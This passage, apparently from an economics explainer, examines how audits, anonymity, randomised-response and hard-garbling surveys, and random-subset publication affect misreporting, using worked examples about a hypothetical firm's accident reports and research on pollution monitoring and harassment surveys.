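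Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. They then fitted a model of politicians' choices to the data to separate the fear of losing votes from the fear of other consequences, such as prosecution. In the model, fear of these other consequences accounted for most of the reduction. Unlike the 8% estimate, which relies on the random selection for audit, this result depends on the model's assumptions.

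The 8% comes from comparing audited municipalities with ones that had never been audited, so it leaves out any effect the programme had on the second group. Those municipalities could still be drawn in the next lottery, and some may have behaved better because of it. The estimate also counts only the corruption that auditors detected, so it would be too large if officials learned from their first audit how to hide things. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that the same audits did little to reduce corruption among the bureaucrats under those politicians, even though Brazilian law provides for severe sanctions. Management improved only in highly corrupt municipalities, and only for four years.

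### When the polluter hires the auditor

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit environmental audits, so the audit probability, a in the honesty condition, was effectively 1. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher, so d was close to 0.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years at 473 plants, half of which were randomly chosen to come under new rules. Auditors for those plants were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as judged by these repeat measurements.

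Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it was not. The plants then reduced their pollution, which matters because more honest reports would be of limited use if the plants kept polluting as much as before.

Random assignment stops a plant from rewarding a lenient auditor with next year's contract, and paying auditors from a central pool stops it from withholding the fee. The repeat measurements give even an independent auditor a reason to visit the plant and take the readings properly. But plants under the new rules got the whole package, so comparing the two halves can't show how much each part contributed, or whether a cheaper version would have been enough.

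Some auditors worked for plants in both halves of the experiment, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come simply from finding more honest auditors. The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, but a change between the years is only weak evidence of its effect, because auditors and plants had also had a year to learn that the repeat measurements were real.

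### Norwegian firms that audited themselves

Norway's environmental agency ran a small experiment in which it randomly assigned some firms to check their own compliance and others to be visited by inspectors, so the two groups should have had about the same number of real violations. Telle (2013), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, found that on-site audits detected more violations than self-audits did, and took this as evidence of under-reporting. Some of the difference may be due to inspectors' skill, since a trained inspector will notice violations that an honest manager misses.

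The agency also told some firms that it would audit more often. Telle found that this announcement had no effect on compliance, although an actual audit raised later compliance substantially. This is the least encouraging result in the field for anyone hoping to deter misreporting by announcing an audit probability. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and in Denmark letters threatening an audit did change what people reported. Still, a regulator would be unwise to assume that firms will believe an announced audit rate before they have seen audits happen.

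### What a known schedule costs

A published audit schedule can show people when they won't be checked. Under the US Clean Air Act, many air-quality monitors take a reading once every six days, on a public schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data, which also cover the days between readings, and found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days, with particle pollution about 1.6% higher on average.

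Polluters appear to cut back briefly when the monitor is running. The gap widened in periods of high pollution, when a city was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests to Zou that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps are closely associated with mining and wood product manufacturing. The satellite data cover whole areas, so they can't prove that any particular plant changed its output.

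A plant that knows when it will be monitored can make its official emissions look lower than they are. Suppose it emits 100 units a day but cuts back to 80 on the one day in six when the monitor runs. Its true average is 96.7, but its official average is 80. If the regulator took the same number of readings on random days, the plant would not know when to cut back, and would have to emit 80 units every day to get an official average of 80. The regulator should therefore publicly commit to the odds of a check but keep the dates secret.

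Whoever operates a monitor can choose when it fails to record. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, began with a Jersey City monitor that people suspected officials of switching off during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. It took 33% fewer readings on days with a pollution alert. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters with similar gaps in 14 metropolitan areas. These gaps don't prove intent, but they give an auditor good reason to examine missing readings as closely as reported ones.

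### The conditions for a useful audit

In the successful programmes, auditors could compare reports with other evidence. Engineers could estimate what an Indonesian road should have cost, and technicians in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions again. The Danish results suggest that audits are most useful when such evidence exists but nobody has collected it yet. Audits there added almost nothing when employers had already supplied the figures. Even a thorough auditor will find little when a transaction leaves no evidence.

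Penalties matter when authorities apply them. In a study of Norwegian environmental enforcement, *A dissolving paradox*, Nyborg and Telle (2004) found that minor violations were common and the authorities did little about them, while serious violations were rarer and firms that committed them faced a credible threat of punishment. Without that distinction, the Norwegian data showed a pattern that had long puzzled economists, in which firms seemed to obey the rules despite rare inspections and rarer fines. There was less than one inspection per firm a year, and few of the violators that inspectors caught were fined. Avis and his co-authors also used a model to attribute most of the improvement in Brazil to consequences outside elections. In the Norwegian tax audits, people sometimes improved without a fine, but the results can't be used to distinguish confused taxpayers from dishonest ones.

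The last condition is that the auditor must not depend on the firm for money, and a rule about who pays the audit fee is not enough to ensure this. In China, outside firms operate the stations that measure each city's air pollution, and which firm a city gets is unrelated to the city's economy or environment. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) finds that cities nevertheless gave other contracts to the firms running their monitors. Air pollution dropped noticeably around the time a city signed such a contract, as one would expect if the operator were returning a favour. A regulator that assigns auditors at random and pays them from a pool therefore also has to watch what other business they do with the firms they check.

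## What removing names does, with the evidence from surveys

Removing the names from published figures makes a lie less useful for impressing customers. But unlike random audits, which make lying riskier, it also gives a firm such as Alder less to lose by lying. Its workers can't look up its figure and tell a journalist that it is wrong, and customers won't think worse of the firm if an auditor later corrects the record.

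The honesty condition shows which effect is larger. Suppose again that Alder gains 1 from the lie and loses 9 if caught. The loss now consists of a fine of 4 and damage to its reputation worth 5, which Alder suffers only if the public finds out. The gain comes partly from impressing customers and partly from lowering the industry average. Without names, the lie can't impress customers, but Alder's reputation is no longer at risk. The table shows the chance of detection (ad) that would keep Alder honest.

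| Where the gain of 1 comes from | Every name published | No names published | Only proven liars named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 from customers, 0.3 from the average | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| 0.3 from customers, 0.7 from the average | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| All from the average | 10% | 20% | 10% |

With these invented numbers, removing every name reduces the need for audits only if customers account for more than about 56% of the gain. If Alder mainly wants to move the average, anonymity makes its lie less risky and the regulator has to audit more. In the last column, the regulator publishes the figures without names but announces which firms its auditors have caught lying. This keeps the risk to a liar's reputation without exposing honest firms that have bad accident rates.

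### Lying when nobody can check

Many people tell the truth even when they would gain by lying, contrary to what the honesty condition assumes. In a common laboratory test, participants roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. The experimenter can't tell who lied, but if far more than a sixth of the participants report the best number, some of them must have. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Its further experiments suggested that people do this mainly because they want to be honest and want others to see them as honest. Anonymity weakens only the wish to be seen as honest.

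*Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) compared games in which the experimenter could check the true outcome with games in which they couldn't. Most liars claimed the best possible outcome. But when the experimenter couldn't check, more participants told a partial lie, claiming a better number than their own but not the best one. This is probably because a top score looks suspicious, while a smaller lie still earns some money and lets the person pass for honest. Firms reporting figures nobody can verify might likewise change a 6 to a 4 instead of a 0, and the smaller change would be harder to spot in the data.

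These experiments involve individuals and small sums. Several people handle a company's accident rate before it reaches the regulator, and the manager who signs the form may not feel personally responsible for the figure.

### Recovering a true share from noisy answers

Surveys about drug use, tax evasion or theft at work are a simpler case, because respondents usually gain nothing from a false answer except avoiding shame or trouble. In 1965 Warner proposed a method called randomised response for such questions. *Eliciting Private Information with Noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2013) describes a version in which each respondent receives one of two opposite statements at random, and the interviewer doesn't know which.

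Suppose a regulator wants to know how many of 1,000 plant managers have ever left an accident off the log. Each manager privately rolls a ten-sided die, then answers yes or no to one of two statements. The statement is "I have left an accident off the log" for a roll of 1 to 7, and "I have never left an accident off the log" for a roll of 8 to 10. The regulator hears only the yes or no.

If 200 managers have done it and everyone answers truthfully, about 140 of them get the incriminating statement and say yes. Of the other 800, about 240 get the opposite statement and also say yes. The regulator counts 380 yeses, or 38%.

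It can now work backward. If no manager had ever left an accident off, 30% would have said yes, and if all of them had, 70% would have. The observed 38% lies a fifth of the way from 30% to 70%, so the true share is 20%. In general, if p is the chance of getting the incriminating statement and y is the share of yeses,

true share = (y − (1 − p))/(2p − 1)

A yes is now fairly weak evidence about the manager who gave it. It raises the chance that this manager omitted an accident from 20% to 37%, because most yeses come from managers who didn't. The die also makes the estimate less precise. With truthful answers to a direct question, 1,000 managers would give an estimate accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. With the die, the margin is about 7.5 points, and the regulator would need roughly nine times as many managers to reduce it to 2.5. In an industry of twenty firms, the margin would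 exceed 50 points, so the regulator could not learn much about Alder's industry this way.

Researchers can rarely check such estimates, because they seldom know the true share. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) compared what people in Mississippi said about their vote in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure with the official result. Direct questions significantly underestimated the vote against the measure, while randomised response and other indirect methods came much closer. The official result is only a total, so false answers in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

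The list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a count. Researchers give one random group a few harmless statements and ask only how many apply. Another group gets the same statements plus the sensitive one, and the difference between the average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. An and Liu (2020), in *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions*, tested the method's assumptions on data from five published articles and found that the assumptions failed in most of the applications. Careless answers alone can badly bias the estimate. By An and Liu's formula, if the true share is 10% and a fifth of each group picks a count at random, the estimate is 18%.

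### More truth but less information

Blume and colleagues tested randomised response in a laboratory, where they knew every true answer. They had 304 students play 40 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, a computer showed one student in the pair a square or a triangle, with equal probability. The square stood for the trait people want to hide. That student answered a yes-or-no question about the shape, and the partner then estimated how likely the shape was to be a square.

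A truthful answer earned a bonus of 50 units of experimental money in some sessions and 25 in others. But the participant lost up to 200 units, in proportion to how likely the partner thought a square was. In the direct version the question was always "Was triangle selected?" In the randomised version there was a 40% chance that the question was "Was square selected?" instead, and the partner didn't know which one the computer had asked. These are the results from the last 20 rounds:

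| | Direct, bonus 50 | Direct, bonus 25 | Randomised, bonus 50 | Randomised, bonus 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful answers about a square | 37% | 19% | 89% | 79% |
| Truthful answers about a triangle | 98% | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| Information per answer (bits) | 0.173 | 0.080 | 0.026 | 0.016 |

The bottom row shows how much an answer revealed about the shape, in bits, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (certainty). Randomisation made participants with a square far more truthful, yet their partners learned less. Most of the loss came from the noise. Even if every participant had been truthful, they would have said yes 40% of the time with a square and 60% of the time with a triangle, which would have revealed only about 0.03 bits. In the direct version, many participants with a square lied, but almost everyone who said no had a square.

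In theory, everyone should have said yes to the direct question given these payments, so the answers should have revealed nothing. But participants were more honest than the payments alone would predict. The advantage of direct questions also shrank when the bonus for truth was smaller relative to the stigma. Randomised response may therefore be more useful for questions that almost nobody would answer honestly if asked directly.

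The noise also gave participants a new reason to lie. In the randomised version, a "no" was slight evidence that the participant had a square, and participants avoided it. They answered truthfully at least 93% of the time when the true answer was "yes", but only 63% to 84% of the time when it was "no". Some of those who falsely answered "yes" had a triangle and nothing to hide. Warner's formula can't correct for this. Applied to these answers, it would put the share of squares below 10% in the sessions with the larger bonus and below zero in the others, when the true share was half. With a 40% chance of the incriminating question, the formula multiplies any bias in the share of "yes" answers by five.

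In the published 2019 version of their paper, Blume and colleagues conclude that behaviour best fitted a stable pattern in which answers carry some information but aren't fully truthful. An increase in embarrassing answers is therefore weak evidence that a survey's estimate is accurate.

### Letting the surveyor switch the answers

Randomised response relies on respondents to follow the die. In another version, people who roll 1 or 2 must say yes whatever the truth, and the rest answer honestly. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, point out that a worker who fears retaliation can ignore the instruction to say yes. If workers with nothing to report do this, the only remaining yeses come from people with a real complaint, and the method no longer protects them. The paper cites a 2020 study by Chuang and co-authors in which respondents often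 ignored the instruction and gave the least sensitive answer.

Alternatively, the surveyor's system can add the randomness instead of the respondent. In what economists call hard garbling, the system records a fixed share of the noes as yeses. Suppose 60 of 1,000 workers have been harassed and all 60 report it, while the system switches 20% of the 940 noes. The file then contains 248 complaints. The surveyor knows the switching rate and can recover the true number, since (248 − 200)/0.8 = 60. But a supervisor who gets hold of the file can't identify the real victims, because about three in four recorded complaints are artificial.

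In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder (2024) analysed randomised response and hard garbling for workplaces where people fear retaliation. Their theory predicts that hard garbling will help, but that randomised response will do no better than a direct question because respondents will ignore the die. In their laboratory experiments, hard garbling did beat direct questions, but randomised response also worked better than predicted. Behaviour moved towards the theoretical prediction when participants could learn from other people's experience. Chassang and Zehnder conclude in the 2019 working paper that organisations can't rely on randomised response for regular use. Some false accusations persisted in the experiments, which slightly biased their estimates of how much each survey design helped.

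Boudreau and colleagues used hard garbling in a phone survey that asked 2,245 workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh about their direct supervisors. When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threatening behaviour. With hard garbling, the estimated rates were 290%, 271% and 45% higher, after correcting for the artificial complaints.

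For some workers, the surveyors left out the names of the worker's supervisor and production team, but this did not significantly increase reporting. Leaving out the team may have seemed a small protection, since the callers had reached the workers on their own phones. Boudreau and colleagues note that leaving out team names also makes it impossible to calculate how harassment is spread across teams.

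Where the survey kept team names and switched answers, those calculations changed what the company could sensibly do. About 72% of teams had at least one worker who reported threats, and 40% had at least one who reported sexual harassment, so the company could hardly dismiss every supervisor responsible. A team with at least one victim of sexual harassment had only an 8% chance of having a second, so requiring two complaints before the company acts would miss most cases.

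Nobody knows the true rate of harassment in those factories, so the higher figures could include mistakes. Workers surveyed with hard garbling also heard stronger general assurances of security in the original script, which might explain part of the increase. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, a plan dated December 2025, describes a larger test with 5,377 workers that makes the assurances as similar as possible. In it, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues report that the original result held up in a separate community survey and a pilot experiment.

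The new survey, scheduled for late December 2025 to February 2026, compares switching rates of 1% and 20%. The higher rate gives workers much more protection. In the example above, a recorded complaint would be genuine 24% of the time at the 20% rate and 86% of the time at the 1% rate. If both rates lead to the same amount of reporting, that may be because workers value even slight deniability, and the surveyor could use the lower rate to get cleaner data. Workers also answer a question about fatal accidents at their firm. The researchers can compare the answers with newspaper reports to see whether hard garbling produces false complaints.

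### Anonymous to the public or to everyone

The surveys show what people say when nobody intends to check their individual answers, but a regulator that wants to audit Alder needs to know which figure Alder sent. Anonymity towards the public allows this, because the regulator keeps the names and publishes the figures without them. The publication delay that the Wheatley Review recommended for LIBOR has the same advantage.

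Under full anonymity the regulator doesn't know the names either. An auditor can't trace a false figure to the firm that reported it, or tell which figure to compare with a plant's records. The chance of catching any particular liar falls to zero, so anyone who would gain from lying is better off doing so, however large the official fine. The regulator also can't check that every firm reported, or that none reported twice. It can still test the reports as a group, much as an experimenter can notice too many sixes in a set of reported die rolls. If insurance claims imply an average of 5.5 accidents and the reports imply 4.5, at least one firm has probably lied.

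Hard garbling similarly limits how severely an organisation can respond to a complaint, as Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge. A recorded complaint may be artificial, so it can't by itself justify dismissing a supervisor.

Full anonymity removes the fear of the regulator, which remains when names are hidden only from the public. It is therefore attractive when fear is the main reason for lying, as it probably was for the garment workers. It is a poor fit for Alder's report because it doesn't remove the influence motive.

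A regulator can collect named reports from firms, audit some of them and publish the figures without names, while also surveying workers in a way that hides each worker's answer even from the regulator. If the workers' answers imply many more accidents than the firms reported, the regulator has grounds for more audits, although the survey alone would not justify a fine. Leaving out names protects the firms only as long as outsiders can't trace a published figure back to its source.

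### When an audit gives away the informant

Workers can also tell the regulator that their employer has hidden an accident. A confidential channel keeps the complaint secret, but Alder will notice if auditors turn up the following week. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) argue that formal anonymity offers little protection when only a few people know the facts. If two police officers patrol together and one misbehaves, only the other can have reported it. They cite experiments in which people were no more willing to report through anonymous channels than through channels that recorded names.

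Their solution is to make audits depend less on complaints. Suppose only one worker saw the accident, and Alder thinks there is a 10% chance that this worker has complained. If the regulator always audits after a complaint and audits 10% of other firms, an audit raises Alder's estimate to 53%. If it audits after half of all complaints and audits 25% of other firms, an audit raises the estimate only to 18%. The worker can then plausibly say that the auditors came by chance.

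The drawback of this protection is that the regulator ignores half of the complaints and audits some firms that nobody has accused. Alder's suspicion depends on the ratio between the two audit rates, so it would stay at 18% if the rates rose to 80% and 40%. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore recommend first choosing a ratio at which people are willing to complain, and then increasing both rates in proportion. As with other audit rules, the regulator has to commit to the rates in advance, because it will be tempted to follow up every credible complaint.

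In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) extend this idea to a long series of audits. They particularly have in mind employees of AI developers, who often see risks before outsiders do. In their model, the auditor knows every complaint, but the organisations see only who gets audited. A number δ limits how much the whole series may reveal about any single complaint. If δ = 0.1, the audits can raise an organisation's chance of correctly guessing whether that complaint exists by at most 5 percentage points, even if the organisation knows about every other complaint.

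The obvious way to provide this protection is to audit a random organisation some of the time and the one with the most complaints the rest of the time. Richter and Kusner prove that, under their guarantee, this mixed rule's chance of picking the organisation with the most complaints can exceed that of purely random selection by at most δ. With twenty organisations, random selection picks it 5% of the time, so with δ = 0.1 the mixed rule picks it at most 15% of the time.

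They propose adding random noise to a running count of complaints about each organisation and auditing the one with the highest noisy count. One extra complaint barely changes an organisation's chance of being audited, but one with far more complaints than the rest will probably be audited. In simulations this worked much better than the mixed rule, although simulations can't show whether frightened employees would trust it. The protection weakens when the same person complains repeatedly. With δ = 0.1, five complaints from one person could improve the employer's guess by up to 25 points.

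## What publishing only a random subset changes

The regulator in Alder's industry publishes five of the twenty accident reports, chosen at random, with names removed. No published study seems to have modelled or tested this combination as a remedy for misreporting. Its effect on lying can be worked out from the honesty condition, but nobody has measured whether real firms would respond that way.

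Two theoretical papers study similar settings. *How Good Are Privacy Guarantees?* (Acemoglu, Fallah and colleagues, 2023) analyses a platform that keeps a random share of its users' records and shuffles them so that nobody can tell whose they are, but it leaves out misreporting. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) includes misreporting. In one example, a retailer identifies a customer with expensive tastes to an insurer half the time, and otherwise puts the customer in a group that gets a discount. Customers with modest tastes always go into that group, so those with expensive tastes are tempted to pretend theirs are modest. The odds of disclosure therefore affect the temptation to lie, but the retailer is trying to make a profit, and the insurer knows which customer each disclosure concerns.

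### How far a lie moves the average

Suppose the regulator decides whether to send extra inspectors by looking at the average of the five published reports instead of all twenty. Alder's 2-point lie would move the full average by 0.1. It would move the average of five by 0.4, but only when Alder's report is drawn, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected effect is still 0.1. The same holds for a 10-point lie, which would move the full average by 0.5 and the average of five by 2 a quarter of the time.

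The same is true for any sample size. If a firm misstates its figure by s and the regulator draws n of N reports, the lie counts with probability n/N and then moves the average by s/n. Its expected effect is

(n/N) × (s/n) = s/N

Because the number of reports drawn cancels out, only a larger industry reduces the expected effect of a false report. The same would apply to a benchmark interest rate based on a random selection of banks' quotes.

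The draw can still discourage lying, because it makes the result of a lie uncertain. A manager who dislikes risk prefers a certain change of 0.1 to a one-in-four chance of 0.4. If the manager valued changes by their square root, a simple way to represent dislike of risk, the draw would halve the value of the lie. A bank that places many such bets would care much less about the uncertainty of each.

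Publishing a random subset can also make a lie less likely to change a decision that depends on a threshold. If all twenty reports are published, Alder's lie is certain to bring the average below 5 and keep the extra inspectors away. If five are published, the lie changes the decision only if the draw picks Alder and the other four reports total between 19 and 21. If the other firms' rates have a standard deviation of 2, both conditions hold about 5% of the time.

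But the draw also makes some lies worth trying that could not work if the regulator used the full average. If the other nineteen firms had averaged 5.5, Alder could not have brought the full average down to 5 by reporting 4. With a draw of five, the same lie would keep the inspectors away about 5% of the time. The draw therefore best deters lies meant to influence the regulator when firms can predict that the full average will be close to the threshold. It also makes the regulator's decisions less reliable. If all twenty firms reported honestly and averaged 5.05, the regulator would send extra inspectors only about half of the time.

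A random draw can also make it harder to bribe a firm to misreport. Suppose a trade association offers Alder money to report 4. If the regulator publishes every report by name, the association can check that Alder did so. With a draw, Alder could take the money and report 6, and three times out of four its report would not be published. If the association pays only when it sees a 4 next to Alder's name, it has to offer four times as much for the same expected payment. If reports are published without names, a 4 might belong to another firm. This protection disappears if Alder can prove what it filed, for example with an official receipt that shows the figure.

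### Lies that pay only when customers see them

The random draw affects the signalling motive more directly. Suppose for now that the published reports carry names, and let v be what Alder gains if customers see the false figure. If the regulator publishes a random share q of the reports, Alder's expected gain from lying falls from v to qv.

Whether this makes Alder more honest depends on how lies come to light. Suppose that auditors never visit, and that lies are exposed only when someone reads the published figures and recognises a false one. If readers expose a published lie with probability r, the expected return from lying is

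q × [(1 − r)v − rF]

Publishing fewer reports reduces the gain and the penalty by the same proportion. If the expression in brackets is positive, lying is worthwhile whether the regulator publishes every report or one in a hundred.

Confidential audits change this, because auditors can visit a firm whether or not the draw picks its report. If the regulator corrects any lie the auditors find before it publishes, the honesty condition becomes

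ad ≥ qv/(qv + F)

Suppose that v is 10, F is 30 and the chance of detection, ad, is 10%. If the regulator publishes every report, Alder gains 6 on average by lying, and the regulator would need a 25% chance of detection to deter this. If it publishes a quarter of the reports, Alder loses 0.75 on average by lying, and a chance of about 7.7% would be enough. With a 10% chance of detection, the regulator could publish up to a third of the reports before lying became worthwhile.

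This works only if nearly all of the gain comes from customers who see the report. The table shows the chance of detection the regulator needs when some of the gain comes from other sources, such as avoiding inspections.

| Where the gain of 10 comes from | All reports published | Half published | A quarter published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All from customers | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| 7 from customers, 3 from elsewhere | 25% | 18% | 14% |
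| All from elsewhere | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With a 10% chance of detection, publishing a quarter of the reports deters Alder from misreporting only if at least 89% of what it would gain comes from customers.

The regulator has to wait until the reports arrive before randomly choosing which ones to publish. If firms knew beforehand whose reports would be published, those firms could lie and the others would have no need to. Polluters similarly cut back on days when they knew a monitor was running.

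Firms can also undo the effect of the random draw by publishing their own figures. Alder could put its figure of 4 on its website whether or not the regulator published it. If firms with low rates did this routinely, customers might assume that any firm that stayed silent had a high rate, and the gain from a false low figure would return to close to v. The regulator would have to forbid such advertising or persuade customers not to trust figures it hasn't published.

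### What the draw adds once names are gone

Removing the names already brings the gain v close to zero, so multiplying it by q makes little difference.

A model by Acemoglu and colleagues indicates how much extra privacy the draw provides. Each user's record is a single number that combines a part common to all users, such as how widespread a virus is, with a part private to that user. Their "mask-shuffle" mechanism hides each record with probability 1 − q and gives the platform the rest in random order, without names. They prove that no other mechanism reveals less about the private parts, in total, while revealing the same amount about the common part.

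Their formulas give the following results for 20 users. The percentages show how much the release reduces the uncertainty about each part.

| What is released | Learned about the common part | Learned about each private part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every record, with names | 95% | 95% |
| Every record, shuffled | 95% | 0.24% |
| A random quarter, shuffled | 81% | 0.20% |

Shuffling provides nearly all of the privacy. Publishing only a random quarter of the records adds very little more, and it reduces what readers learn about the common part by about 15%. These results come from a model in which each record contains only one number. If an accident report still contained identifying details such as headcount, withholding it would protect the firm much more than shuffling alone.

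Acemoglu and colleagues also find that platforms may prefer designs that leave users worse off. For example, a platform could promise to use nobody's data unless everyone shares. Each user knows that refusing would stop everyone from learning anything about the virus, and this pressure lets the platform offer less privacy. A scheme for accident reports could have a similar problem if the people who wanted the data also set q.

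The draw also makes the published data less precise. For a random sample without repeats, the standard error of the average is

(S/√n) × √(1 − n/N)

where S is the standard deviation of all the reports. The second factor reflects how much of the industry the sample covers, and it reaches zero when the regulator publishes everything. If S is 2 in an industry of twenty firms, the results are:

| Reports published | Standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
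| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.77 | ±1.5 |
| 10 | 0.45 | ±0.9 |
| 15 | 0.26 | ±0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Readers with five reports could not reliably tell an industry that averages 5 accidents from one that averages 6. In an industry of 1,000 firms, publishing the same share would give a margin of error of about 0.2 accidents, so a random subset is much more useful for large groups.

The regulator can avoid this loss by publishing the average of all twenty reports alongside the five individual ones, as it does in Alder's industry. But a firm that wants to move that average then has the same influence over it as it would without a random draw.

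### Testing readers' claims on withheld records

The regulator can use the fifteen unpublished reports to test claims that readers make from the five published ones. If a consultant says that firms with night shifts have more accidents, the regulator can check whether the pattern also appears in the reports the consultant hasn't seen.

*Screening p-Hackers* (Echenique and He, 2021) proposes a related way to catch people who search through data until something looks significant. Statistical agencies such as the US Census Bureau already add random noise to data before publication to protect privacy, and the paper suggests that the same noise can also serve as bait for these people.

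Suppose an agency has data on 20 people, showing whether each has a disease and which of a vast number of genetic markers they carry. Before publishing, the agency flips 5% of the marker entries at random. A researcher with no theory searches the published data until one marker matches the disease in all 20 people. Policymakers then test that marker on the original data. If the marker matched by luck, it passes only if the agency flipped none of its 20 entries, and the chance of that is 36%. Without the noise, it would always pass. In the model, a researcher who starts with only two plausible markers can still easily tell which is right, because 5% noise rarely hides the difference between them.

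Echenique and He acknowledge that withholding a random set of rows is another way to test claims. They prefer noise because it is closer to what agencies already do and suits records that depend on one another, such as successive months of an economic series. Reports from separate firms are more independent, so withholding some of them is a reasonable choice. Both methods catch false claims about the data but cannot reveal that the data themselves are false. If Alder reported 4 instead of 6, the regulator's original file also contains a 4.

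### How much one record can change

Differential privacy, a standard from computer science, limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. Adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the publisher chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, a result that had a 20% chance without Alder's record can have at most about a 22% chance with it. Publishers usually do this by adding noise.

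A random draw provides a different limit. With probability 1 − q, the release doesn't contain Alder's record, so nothing Alder reported can affect it. Alder's report can therefore change the probability of any outcome by at most q, which is 25 percentage points here. The limit also covers whatever customers and journalists later do with the release. The same is true of differential privacy, where any later use of a result stays within the original bound, according to notes from the University of Pennsylvania.

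The random draw alone does not satisfy the standard definition of differential privacy, because any record it picks appears in full. Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, also uses a looser version that allows a small extra change in probability. The paper notes that researchers usually take this extra to be negligible, and a quarter is far too large for that.

Sampling is more useful when combined with noise. If a noisy calculation satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1, running it on a random quarter of the records reduces ε to about 0.36. *On the Benefits of Sampling in Privacy Preserving Statistical Analysis* (Lin, Wang and Rane, 2013) examines sampling as an added protection of this kind.

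Liu (2025), in *Worst-Case Privacy*, disputes that a random draw makes a release more private. Liu starts from the principle that if revealing everyone's data is unacceptable, so is revealing the data of a random 10% of people. The principle reflects laws that treat privacy as an individual right, such as the US law against any census publication that would identify a particular person's data. The odds of being drawn still affect a firm's incentive to lie, because the firm chooses its report before it knows whether it will be picked. But Liu's principle better describes the position of the five firms whose reports the regulator publishes, since the draw does not protect them.

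Limiting the effect of each record also limits what anyone can gain by lying. In 2007, McSherry and Talwar used this in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* to design rules under which people have little incentive to misreport. *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design*, a set of 2014 course notes from the University of Pennsylvania, calls a rule approximately truthful if, with payoffs from 0 to 1, nobody can raise their expected payoff by more than ε by lying. Publishing a random fraction q of the reports similarly caps the expected gain at q on the same scale. If the release can be worth at most 10 to Alder, publishing a quarter of the reports limits Alder's expected gain from lying to 2.5, the qv calculated earlier.

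The draw provides much less protection against colluding groups. Under differential privacy, the combined influence of four firms grows roughly in proportion to their number, so it stays small if ε is small. McSherry and Talwar therefore describe their rules as resilient to coalitions. But when the regulator draws five reports out of twenty, it has a 72% chance of picking at least one from a group of four colluding firms.

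### Why privacy is not enough

People may have little incentive to lie and still have no incentive to tell the truth. Xiao argues that people need some outside reason to take part honestly, and that a privacy guarantee doesn't supply one. Chen, Chong and colleagues attribute a similar point to Nissim and co-authors in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*. If a report hardly affects the result, the reporter gains little from either honesty or lying. Slight embarrassment about the truth, or the effort of finding it out, may then be enough to make someone answer falsely.

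Xiao shows that adding privacy to a rule that makes people honest can give them a reason to lie. Suppose a town wants to build a clinic on a street that runs from 0 to 1, and every resident wants it as close to home as possible. If the town builds at the median reported address, nobody gains by lying. The exponential mechanism, a well-known private alternative, chooses a site at random but favours sites with a low total distance from the reported addresses. Xiao proves that this rule isn't truthful at any level of privacy. When the choice is very random, for example, someone who lives at 0.8 does better by claiming to live at 1, because the lie makes sites at the far left less likely.

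A rule that already makes honesty worthwhile can be adapted to protect privacy too. Xiao counts how many people gave each answer, adds noise to the counts and applies the truthful rule to the noisy counts. This works when there are only a few possible answers and no single person has much effect on the quality of the result. A regulator collecting accident reports would similarly need something that makes honesty worthwhile, such as audits, before considering how much to publish.

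Some people also care about privacy for its own sake, and they may lie even under a rule that is both private and truthful. Xiao warns that this can happen when a release closely resembles the original database. A random subset of complete records resembles it even if the regulator has removed the names.

Chen, Chong and colleagues are more optimistic about voters who care about privacy. In a two-candidate election, officials could add some noise to the count and announce only the winner. If two-thirds of voters prefer one candidate, a single vote almost never changes the result, so the result reveals almost nothing about any one voter and honest voting involves hardly any loss of privacy. As the noise increases, that loss shrinks faster than the vote's influence, and with enough noise honest voting becomes worthwhile. This argument relies on voters benefiting when their honest votes count.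 It does not carry over to Alder's accident report, because Alder benefits when a false figure counts.

Other research on privacy avoids the problem by assuming that someone can check the answers. In *Take it or Leave it*, Ligett and Roth (2012) distinguish between getting people to take part in a survey and getting them to answer truthfully. They pay people to take part, and they mention requiring evidence, such as documents or a blood sample, as one way to get truthful answers.

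### Rewarding agreement with other reports

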